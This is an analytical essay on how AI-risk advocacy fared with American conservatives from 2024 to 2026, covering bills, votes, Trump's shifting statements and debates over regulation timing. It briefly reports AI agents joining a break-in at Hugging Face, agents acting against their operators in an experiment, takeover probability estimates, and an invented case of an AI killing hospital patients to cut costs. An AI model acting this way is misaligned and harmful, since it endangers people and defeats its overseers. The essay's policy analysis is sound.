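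The president did not mention AI or totalitarianism, and one small group cannot represent religious conservatives. But the usual explanations for conservative indifference do not fit its members, who have not been put off by a carbon tax or a regulator and already care about strangers in distant countries. If they believe that God will not let humanity end in an accident, neither a patriotic message nor a market-friendly policy addresses their reason for doubt. Such beliefs are not confined to one campus. In the YouGov survey, 19% of Republicans put a religious apocalypse among the most likely causes of human extinction.

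Another conservative who had discussed effective altruism with like-minded friends admired how the American constitution divides power between the states and the federal government, so that the country could survive if a few states fell to tyranny. An argument about AI-enabled coups might interest him, while the students in Idaho might respond better to one about protecting the poor from an epidemic.

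The Idaho group did change its mind about one cause, factory farming. Under their church's health code, members should limit how much meat they eat, but few do. After the group discussed the issue and what their faith requires, several members gave up meat or all animal products, which surprised the president.

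## What happened when AI risk was put to American conservatives?

When Donald Trump won the presidency again in November 2024, people who worked on AI risk had few contacts on the American right. Earlier that year, AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), had surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists, and fewer than 2% of respondents called themselves conservative. Less than two years after the election, Republican senators were publicly contradicting Trump about the dangers of AI. Advocates for AI safety contributed to that change, but so did many people who disliked AI for other reasons.

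### An essay and a speech

AE Studio's staff spent months talking to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won, then published their pitch in late 2024 as *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They argued that conservatives want to preserve civilisation's institutions, so preventing AI from disempowering humanity is a conservative aim in the most basic sense. They also presented alignment as part of beating China, because an AI system that escaped control "would threaten American sovereignty just as much as a Chinese-built one". They wanted a public-private research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and didn't ask for a slowdown or much regulation.

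By their account, this went better than they had expected. They first explained how little anyone understands about what happens inside AI models, then described weak security at American laboratories and Chinese theft of their secrets. Their listeners included members of the House task force on AI and senior congressional staff. Once they had absorbed the subject, some listeners began proposing measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute.

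The essay names no lawmaker who later voted or spent money differently. The research programme that lawmakers liked would also fund the kind of unconventional work AE Studio does, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote. AE Studio's staff thought Trump was probably sympathetic because he had suggested that "super duper AI" was plausible and frightening. That judgement looked poor by September 2026.

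Readers who replied to the essay mostly discussed China. One wrote that arguments about the good of the whole world sound naive in Washington, but that Republican presidents sign agreements with rivals when these serve American interests, as Reagan did. Another replied that Republicans see China as the main threat, so they would be the party least willing to end a race with it. A third wrote a comic dialogue about a driver who fits a bigger engine before a game of chicken, sure that he can steer away in time.

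In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a conservative professor of psychology, took a much harsher message to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many staff from the Trump administration. Miller puts the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity at well over 50%. He had noticed, however, that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived:

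- **Education:** AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area and give the companies ideological control over future generations.
- **Work:** AI systems would arrive like immigrants who take every job and never assimilate, and families would live on welfare.
- **Marriage:** Artificial companions would be so charming that no human partner could compete.
- **Religion:** The developers were building a false god.

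Miller wanted strict regulation and treaties to halt work on superintelligence worldwide, and a campaign to make people see such work as evil. He also rejected the race argument that AE Studio had tried to use, saying that a superintelligence would end up in charge whichever country built it.

He reported good questions afterwards and plenty of interest from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen of *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Allen needed little persuading. He called building a machine greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake, as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

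Some of Miller's critics share his worry about AI. One thought it disrespectful and manipulative for him to talk as if he feared atheism and genetic engineering if he did not. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades, now called himself an agnostic, and had no objection to modest genetic selection. He added that hostility to religion among AI safety researchers had stopped believers from listening to them. The exchange shows a difficulty with moral reframing. An advocate can honestly appeal to an audience's values without holding all of them, but the audience may assume the advocate shares them all. AE Studio's staff had advised finding genuine conservatives for this reason.

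Nobody measured what either effort achieved. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke at the same conference about unemployment caused by AI, and later that month he introduced one of the strictest AI bills in Congress. Miller's speech is very unlikely to have converted him, because he had already been fighting the AI industry that summer.

### The vote on state AI laws

The fight that summer was over preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans had added a ten-year pause on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill, without national rules to replace the state ones. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the campaign for the pause. Its supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules and that China would benefit from the confusion. The bill passed the House before most opponents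 had noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the pause was in it.

The opposition that followed included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. They had several different reasons:

- Angela Paxton, a state senator in Texas, wanted to keep a law her legislature had just passed to protect children.
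- The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to losing their power to protect their own citizens.
- Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show to attack an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists".
- Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms asked senators not to give the companies a free hand.

Greene came closest to mentioning catastrophic risk, when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

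A compromise nearly saved the pause. Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and a Tennessee law protecting musicians' voices. But critics noticed that a state could still lose its exemption if a law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the pause. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to one on 1 July 2025.

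Several groups may have changed Blackburn's mind. IAPP's *A view from DC* says a letter from 130 organisations about the "burden" clause seems to have prompted her. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, mentions child safety advocates, Republican governors and members of the House. Grace Chong, who works for Bannon's show, claims that the show played a key role, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Blackburn had also discussed the pause with Tennessee's attorney general on 18 June, according to a chronology in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

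These accounts are compatible, and together they make this one of the better examples of effective advocacy. A senator reversed her position within days because of a clause that advocates had explained to her. But she already disliked the pause and wanted to protect children and musicians, so the advocates only had to show her that the deal would not do what she wanted, which is much easier than changing what someone wants. The groups that did most of the advocacy were concerned with child safety and states' rights, not extinction.

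The senators were less united than the 99 votes suggest. Cruz himself voted to remove the pause because he had already lost. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who in September 2026 was among the first Republicans to insist that the danger from AI was real. A senator's vote on preemption is therefore weak evidence of what that senator thinks of AI risk.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the pause, blamed its defeat on the right's hostility to large technology companies. "That was the differentiating factor," he said in AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Many Republicans were still angry that social media companies had removed Trump and, as they saw it, suppressed conservative speech during the pandemic. Federalism mattered too, especially to governors. But Blackburn argued that the states had protected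 people while Congress had not, an objection that a decent national law would meet. Both sides were concerned about China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said everyone in the movement wanted to beat China but they had "different prescriptions for doing so".

The vote left existing state laws in place and created no new ones. Later that year, the White House and its allies tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, as Jones recounts in *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order. The order required his administration to list state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge, and states that kept such laws could lose federal broadband money.

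### Hawley's bill and Bannon's signature

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress. It covers AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which at the time meant only the largest. It would work like this:

1. The developer joins a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, it hands over the system's code, training data and weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.
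2. The department tests the system, partly in secret, for signs of loss of control, deception of its operators, usefulness to terrorists or hostile states, and threats to infrastructure.
3. A developer that refuses to take part may not release the system, and pays at least $1 million for every day it breaks the rules.
4. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department recommends a permanent system of federal oversight.

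The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the government access to the industry's most valuable secrets. But it bans release only by developers who refuse to cooperate, so a company could cooperate, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is so wide that, read literally, it includes a customer service chatbot that breaks one of its operator's rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) finds only a handful of small problems and calls the bill an exciting step.

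Hawley's bill names national security, civil liberties and labour markets among the things at risk, and it would also have the department assess whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity". His statement in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from his office, mentioned national security, civil liberties, labour protections and unchecked "Big Tech companies", but not extinction. He may have thought the other reasons would win more support, or he may have cared about them more. Either way, a legislator can sponsor a measure against existential risk without campaigning on it.

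The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and a year later it still had not come to a vote.

Three weeks after Hawley introduced it, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a much more radical proposal, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Prince Harry, eight Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, a national security official under Democratic presidents, also signed, and the number of signatories soon approached 65,000.

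The two broadcasters had no vote in Congress, but Bannon had just shown that he could cause trouble for a senator. Their signatures are better evidence about the institute's wording than about conservative opinion in general. The statement calls for a ban without saying who should enforce it, so someone who would reject a global regulator could still sign. Signatories also didn't have to agree on why superintelligence is dangerous, so Bannon could sign because he distrusts Silicon Valley and a computer scientist could sign because they fear losing control of AI.

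### The April roundtable and the May letter

In March 2026 a new conservative coalition for tougher AI rules announced that it would spend at least $10 million that year. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) lists the Heritage Foundation and several family groups among the coalition's members. In its launch video, the coalition attacked rich companies for spending hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid safeguards.

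On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on the website of Dave Min, a Democrat on the subcommittee, describes four Republicans' very different responses to the subject. Eli Crane of Arizona, a former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". William Timmons of South Carolina asked about fake pornography, and John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American troops kill. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared an AI-run factory to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

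Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company was limiting who could use it, and many of the lawmakers were worried about it. The announcement is more likely to have prompted Crane's question than any advocate's briefing. However, one of the experts, Mark Beall, worked for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. He warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security, a framing much like AE Studio's.

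Outside Congress, conservative activists were asking for more than Trump would give. In May the conservative group Humans First organised a letter asking him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Bannon, and they objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. That same week, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back away from an executive order on AI, as Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, however, most Republican voters sided with the activists on testing.

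### Fifteen million dollars for Republicans

In July 2026, Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to support Republican candidates. The first $7 million or so paid for advertisements supporting conservatives who back regulation, including Senators Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the group would also pay for polls of conservatives. Later advertisements would support a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on advanced chips and other sensitive technology, and members who had kept preemption out of the defence bill.

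The money rewarded politicians for positions they had already taken, so it is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. It was partly meant to protect them from rival spending. Leading the Future, a rival group whose backers include technology investors and executives, had $31 million at the end of June for candidates who wanted lighter regulation. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, promised in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". A fair test would check whether more Republicans took such positions once they could expect help, but nobody has published one.

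Election results would be a bad test, as Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida shows. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had funded a group that supported his campaign. Because both sides paid to help him, we could learn little about AI from whether he won or lost.

The project was also small. AI companies and a few wealthy individuals had given over $180 million to political groups by late September, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), about twelve times the project's $15 million. The total includes money from Anthropic, which had given Public First Action $20 million earlier in the year. A conservative who suspects AI companies of writing their own rules could reasonably ask why one of them was helping to fund the campaign for safeguards.

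Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the industry's own groups were changing their tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Public First Action may have contributed to that backlash, but voters had plenty of reasons unrelated to the group. Many were unhappy about data centres near their homes. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire).

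### "It's not a hoax"

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats. Among the few Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress, while Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked for prudence and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

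Hawley and Blumenthal used the moment to press for a vote on their year-old bill, basing their case on what AI had already done. They said in a letter to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites, removing any remaining doubt about the danger. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR.

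The incidents happened before the insiders' warnings, but the rush of proposals came after the warnings. Congress seems to have taken the warnings as an occasion to act and the incidents as evidence. The timing only suggests this, because Congress is normally away in August. Still, this is a clear example of employees at AI companies getting politicians' attention by speaking out, which Coxon did with one post and no meetings.

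Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown, with support from the heads of rival companies. Trump responded soon after, on 14 September, writing that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT". He also wrote that China would do nothing to hold AI back and that data centres would power the greatest economic boom in history, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

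More than a dozen Republican lawmakers then told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) quotes several of them. "It's not a hoax," said Tillis, who suggested that whoever was advising Trump should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. John Kennedy of Louisiana feared AI systems becoming "an independent species" with values different from ours. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota commented on public opinion rather than on AI, calling Trump's view "the least popular position in America".

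A dozen is about one in 20 Republicans in Congress, and many of the others were unconvinced. Three of them spoke to Raw Story for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that they wanted rules to keep competitors out. Rick Scott of Florida said that businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and always for that reason. He added that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell.

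British parliamentarians had raised a similar suspicion with ControlAI, which answered that some people had given up large sums to speak out. Coxon had done so, but the senators were responding to the companies as well as to him, and Amodei was still running a business. Suspicion of the industry had helped to defeat the pause on state laws in 2025, but in 2026 it made some members of the same party doubt the warnings. Hostility to large technology companies can therefore lead people to support safeguards or to disbelieve in the danger, depending on who is asking for the safeguards.

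Trump and Cruz reached similar conclusions from incompatible premises. Trump wrote that the regulation the companies were requesting would bankrupt them if it were strong, while Cruz thought it would make them permanently dominant. We would expect this from solution aversion, though two politicians' remarks do not prove it.

In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Luke Nicastro (2026), who writes for a magazine that often criticises the Republican leadership from the right, described two other arguments made by Trump's allies. Their main justification had become beating China, and they had begun to blame worry about AI on the influence of effective altruists. Neither argument had persuaded all of Trump's supporters, as Bannon showed when he appeared with Bernie Sanders at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September.

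Republican leaders in Congress did very little. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended Trump and pointed out that the election was only 49 days away. The House passed a bill about the electricity costs of data centres, then went home for six weeks. Voters complain about their power bills, so the bill fits the view that politicians were responding more to voters' immediate worries than to arguments about extinction.

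### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump changed course, or at least his language. On 29 September the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. In American government documents, the term no longer necessarily means AI far beyond human ability.

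On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

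These statements can both hold if the president favours safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily and opposes any that a court could enforce. Policy has so far fitted that position. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the December deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, whereas the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in testing.

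Nobody outside the White House knows why Trump moved, but some explanations fit the dates better than others:

- **Voters.** Cramer's remark suggests that Republicans saw the "hoax" line as a liability, and the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. But Trump was still speaking of guardrails after the elections, so votes cannot be the whole explanation.
- **The companies.** Their chief executives had asked for action in September, and six of them have accepted the December deadlines. The accord gave Trump something to announce without passing a law.
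- **China.** The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September, and Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". It is harder to argue that safeguards will lose a race if the rival says it wants them too.
- **Advocates.** Bannon and his allies had asked in May for compulsory government approval of powerful models. They got a task force and voluntary audits, so they may have helped to change the subject of debate, but they did not get the policy.
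- **AI incidents.** The July break-in gave the risk a concrete example. Trump still used the word "hoax" two months later, so the incident alone had not convinced him.

Pressure from voters and companies probably explains most of the timing. The limits of the new policy owe more to Trump's continuing dislike of regulation. David Sacks, still advising the president, dismissed Amodei's November proposal for legislation as "regulatory capture", much as Cruz had dismissed the warnings in September.

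### How often was tyranny the reason?

Baum's remark might suggest that stable totalitarianism is an important reason for conservatives to worry about AI. If it were, we would expect some of them to have mentioned it during these two years. The table compares the reasons they gave.

| Episode | Main reasons given | Tyranny or surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| AE Studio's pitch, 2024 | American leadership, preserving civilisation | No |
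| Vote on state laws, July 2025 | Children, states' powers, distrust of Big Tech | Indirectly: companies stifling speech |
| Miller's speech, September 2025 | Survival, education, work, marriage, religion | Partly: companies controlling what children learn |
| Hawley's bill, September 2025 | National security, civil liberties, jobs | Partly: "civil liberties" |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Safety and public consent | No |
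| House roundtable, April 2026 | Destruction, fake pornography, military orders | No |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Safety, unaccountable "elites" | Indirectly |
| Republicans who disagreed with Trump, September 2026 | AI escaping human control, evidence from the companies | No |

Fear of a totalitarian government was not the main reason in any of the eight. The closest examples were mostly about companies. Hawley mentioned civil liberties without saying whose surveillance or abuse he meant, and his bill would increase the federal government's power by giving it access to the most advanced models. Miller borrowed Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face, but applied it to a superintelligence rather than a government.

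This count covers public statements, mostly as journalists reported them. Some of these people may fear an AI-enabled dictatorship but choose to talk about children because that works better with voters. No one in these episodes centred an appeal to Republican lawmakers on stable totalitarianism, so we cannot tell how the lawmakers would have responded to one. The episodes do show that conservatives could take up AI risk for quite different reasons.

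Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, who also worked for an AI company, made the plainest appeal to fear of a totalitarian state. He supported the pause on state laws, writing that it would stop California and New York from "handing our future to Communist China".

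## Can engagement fail or do harm?

Engagement can waste effort or backfire, and some of the people who say so take catastrophic risks as seriously as the advocates do. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 led dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action, but also convinced some people that AI companies were frightening the public for profit.

### Waiting for a disaster

Many safety rules followed accidents. Aviation got its rules after a string of crashes, and American regulators became much stricter about nuclear power after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. On this evidence, advocates could skip years of briefings and wait for a "warning shot", the field's term for an AI-caused disaster that changes people's minds.

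The history of American drug law suggests that the briefings matter too. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened the resulting bill. Newspapers then reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and Congress passed a strong law within months. It probably would not have done so without thalidomide, but it drew on Kefauver's existing bill. The law is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, even though the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

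Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that a disaster persuades only people who are ready to interpret it. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In her model, a warning shot works when it meets three conditions:

1. It gives people information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous.
2. They can recognise it quickly.
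3. It points to an appropriate next step.

She imagines an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

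This case is invented, and Elmore's main real example is herself. ChatGPT alarmed her because she had thought for years about whether machines could master language, and within months she had left her job to start PauseAI US. Events in 2026 provide a better test. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes its author's discussions in ministers' offices in Europe after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities. Officials asked whether it was "just hype" and were interested only in cyberattacks. The paper nevertheless accepts that Mythos may have raised awareness of cyber risks more than every civil society group combined.

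The break-ins by AI agents that summer seem to have had a wider effect. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the break-ins created a need for a new kind of regulation, covering how companies develop and test models as well as what they release. Many people who had never attended a briefing were worried too. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

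Elmore is therefore too pessimistic about what an unprepared public can learn from an event, but she has a stronger case about what governments do next. In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations from January. But preparation does not guarantee action. Hawley and Blumenthal had had a bill ready for a year when Coxon's warning appeared, and Congress still did not vote on it.

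One reader of Elmore's essay thought that people who expect sudden openings should act a little differently from people who expect long, slow work. They should keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid using up their credibility too early, and get to know officials before asking them for anything. Elmore agreed with all of this. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, says that almost nobody is working on what to do after an ambiguous incident.

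Waiting also assumes that a smaller disaster will come before the irreversible one. Wiener's point about rare catastrophes applies here, since the worst of them leave nobody to learn the lesson. *Warning shots* suggests that lost jobs could create the political will to act without any catastrophe. It describes concern about AI growing for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026.

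### Research before advocacy

Bad advice can do harm, and nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, which is a good reason to put research first. In a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the prevailing view was that people would do public outreach badly and that it would therefore backfire.

The essay on political will takes the opposite view. It cites an estimate that AI governance in the United States employs the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The author would prefer one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. Reaching one to one with the same total staff would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy.

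The argument is that useful measures already exist but companies do not apply them. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, describes a list of about 40 steps that do not seem very hard and would remove much of the problem. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt has estimated how much political will might help. In his model, the chance of an AI takeover is about 45% if the world carries on much as now. He first put it at 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown, then raised that figure to 19%.

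Greenblatt's numbers are guesses about the value of political will, not about how much of it another advocate could produce. The staffing ratio is similarly limited, because a field with 3.6 researchers per advocate could still need more researchers. Both people behind the comparison also had an interest in the answer. The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and the estimate came from Jason Green-Lowe, whose advocacy group had failed to get funding.

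Several readers challenged the essay in its comments. One doubted that current best practices were enough, or would even remove most of the risk. Another worried that AI systems that keep learning after release might make today's safety tests obsolete. The author replied that nobody can know whether the existing measures are enough until companies apply them, and that outside testing and incident reports would show when the methods begin to fail. This reply is good for measures that produce information, but less convincing for those that merely look reassuring.

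A third reader rejected early legislation altogether, arguing that laws about hypothetical dangers almost always miss the real problem and annoy both industry and voters. This reader therefore expected effective rules to come only after something had gone wrong. The reader also said the public was "overwhelmingly unimpressed by AI", but the polls that autumn did not support this.

The most useful criticism came from a professional advocate who mostly agreed with the essay. In corporate lobbying, this person had relied on large amounts of data about audiences, because some messages have no effect and others make people more hostile. Such research makes each hour of advocacy more effective, and technical research can too. In every presentation to ministers and officials, the essay's author shows the same experiment on AI agents that act against their operators, and considers it the best demonstration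 available. Someone choosing between research and advocacy should probably ask what advocates currently lack, which the overall ratio between the two does not show.

### Rules written too early

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the American government's AI Action Plan, expects superintelligence within about a decade and takes its dangers seriously, but he opposes most proposals to regulate it. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours in September 2025, meaning that early choices limit later ones. Governments seldom revise their rules, so a mistaken one may last.

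Ball gives the example of open models, which anyone can download and run. They might stop a few companies from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, or they might prove too dangerous to allow. A law passed before anyone knows which is true could bring about the outcome lawmakers feared. Another example is AI that learns new skills on the job. If engineers achieve this by giving a model a longer memory, existing rules might need few changes, but if the model rewrites itself as it learns, the risks are quite different. Ball does not want the law to assume either.

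He makes exceptions for well-defined problems. He says governments were right to prepare early for quantum computers because mathematicians could tell them which codes such machines would break. He also changes his position in response to evidence. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, but supported its milder successor, SB 53, a year later. In between, he had seen the first reasoning models and concluded that the dangers might be close.

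Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that a government that waits until the danger is clear may not have time to build the institutions it needs. Early rules also give governments practice, and because AI keeps changing, the danger may never become clear.

The essay on political will traces the disagreement to how likely each side thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose that *p* is the chance of catastrophe if governments wait, *r* is the fraction of that risk that early rules would remove, *H* is the harm a catastrophe would do, and *L* is the expected cost of being stuck with bad rules. Acting early is worthwhile if

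*p* × *r* × *H* > *L*

If early rules would remove a tenth of the risk, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% should accept rules that do up to 5% as much harm as the catastrophe would. At a 1% chance, the limit falls to 0.1%. Ball thinks AI is unlikely to turn on humanity, so he has less reason to hurry.

But this does not fully answer Ball, who fears that bad rules could increase the danger. In that case *r* is negative, and a higher chance of catastrophe becomes a reason to wait. Katja Grace, who studies the risks from AI, replies more directly in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks that badly designed rules will usually slow AI down by accident, which does far less harm than failing to stop something dangerous. She also considers it unlikely that a society that paused AI would never start again. Her reply works for rules that slow everyone, but less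 well for a rule against open models, which could leave the largest companies moving just as fast with fewer competitors.

Waiting can produce bad rules too. In June 2026, after Mythos had alarmed Washington, Trump signed an executive order setting up tests for advanced models. The tests were supposedly voluntary, but Ball argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that they became a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. The government soon had Anthropic's Fable model withdrawn from public use, and seemed to be limiting a new OpenAI model to a few American companies. Ball could fairly take this as proof that officials should not have such powers, but it also suggests that a government with no rules in place will improvise them when it is alarmed.

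Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe a slower version of the same problem in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. When Congress does not pass laws suited to a new technology, it can lock in a bad system, because agencies stretch laws written for other industries and each patch makes the next one harder.

Ball's own interests have changed since the podcast, because he has joined OpenAI to lead a team on AI policy, though he says he will keep an independent voice (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, The Cognitive Revolution). He held his views on early regulation for years before the move. He now points out that the most important decisions will increasingly concern models that companies use internally, which rules triggered by a public release would not cover. MacCarthy and Beier make the same point about the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while companies were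 developing and testing models. A 2024 law that covered only released products would have missed them, as Ball might have predicted, but a duty to report serious incidents wherever they occur would have been useful under almost any forecast.

### Alarm without a request

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the term "pessimization" for campaigns that achieve the opposite of what they want. This can happen when campaigners convince people that something is important without giving them anything useful to do about it. Some ambitious people who encountered early warnings about superintelligence concluded that they should build it first, and more carefully than anyone else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that the same writing on AI doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Warnings can also give people dangerous ideas. For example, a reckless biologist might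 first learn about mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, from someone campaigning against it.

The founding of OpenAI is a serious example of activism defeating itself, because some of the companies now racing to build superintelligence were founded by people who feared it. But other people would have tried to build advanced AI anyway, and nobody can say how much later. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that most of Ngo's cases need no special concept, because campaigns fail for ordinary reasons, and looking for those reasons is more helpful than suspecting that activism tends to defeat itself.

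The essay on political will accepts part of Ngo's argument but says that advocates now have plenty of requests to make, such as enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Having many requests is different from agreeing on one, as events in Britain showed in the autumn of 2026. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to lead the world on AI safety, and ministers were under growing pressure to legislate. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that they had not settled how far the rules should go or which risks to address. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already amounted to a ban on superintelligence, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A minister can more easily give that answer when campaigners want different bills.

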